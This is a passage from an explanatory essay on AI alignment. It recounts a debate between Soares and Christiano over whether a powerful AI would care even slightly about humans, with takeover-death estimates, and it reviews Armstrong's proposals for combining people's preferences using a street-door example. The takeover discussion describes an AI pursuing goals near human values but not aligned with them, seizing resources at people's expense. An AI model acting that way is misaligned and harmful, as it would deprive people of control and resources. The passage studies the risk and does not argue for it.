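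In 2023, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, argued about a much smaller concern in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought an AI with enormous power might care about people very slightly, as people care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that this could be enough for it to leave people alive. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares doubted that even humans have quite this preference. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. Christiano replied that ordinary people who wanted to help would change their approach if the creatures hated it. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought respect for whatever weak creatures happen to exist would not survive long reflection,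 even in humans, but Christiano did not believe people would stamp out 99% of it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives Soares and Yudkowsky's later position and distinguishes having all human values at a low weight from having only some of them. This distinction seems to be the crux, because a thousandth of the weight can secure a thousandth of the resources for people only if the AI cares about what people actually want. If it cares slightly about something similar instead, that could get its full share while people get nothing.

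### Average them or leave them alone

Differences between people raise the same choice between summing and sharing. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong starts with the obvious method of weighting each person's utility function by how intensely she feels, adding the weighted functions, and maximising the total. He worries that this may give a majority too much power, particularly because many preferences are about how other people live.

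People don't need a common answer on matters they can settle separately. Suppose half the residents on a street of twenty houses slightly prefer blue front doors and half slightly prefer green. Averaging their tastes would produce twenty turquoise doors, which nobody wants. If each household chooses its own colour, everyone's slight preference is satisfied and nobody is worse off. But suppose one resident badly wants all the doors to match. If his wish has a strength of 30 and everyone else's preference has a strength of 1, adding up the strengths would require the whole street to paint its doors one colour.

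Armstrong considers removing all preferences about other people. That would deal with Mr Pruitt, but it would also remove most preferences about society and culture, including the wish that other people have basic rights. Slight but widespread concerns for others, which can be valuable, would go too. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discusses Tom Davidson's idea that superintelligence might make it possible to fund things many people care about a little, such as ending poverty. If a million people would each pay up to £2 towards something that costs £1 million, none of them will buy it alone, but they would all be better off if they agreed to pay £1 each.

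His other suggestion is to remove only *anti-altruistic* preferences, such as a wish for others to suffer. Punishment could still be used to deter crimes or satisfy a victim, but a wish for punishment as a matter of abstract justice wouldn't count. Armstrong admits that the line is hard to draw, since wanting high status is difficult to separate from wanting other people to have less of it. This suggestion wouldn't help with the doors either, because Mr Pruitt just wants them to match and wishes nobody any harm.

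Armstrong thinks people might reach a compromise like this themselves if they negotiated in something like a parliament, because they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. The other nineteen households probably do, and would happily agree to let everyone choose their own door. Mr Pruitt would lose, even though he has the strongest preference in the street.
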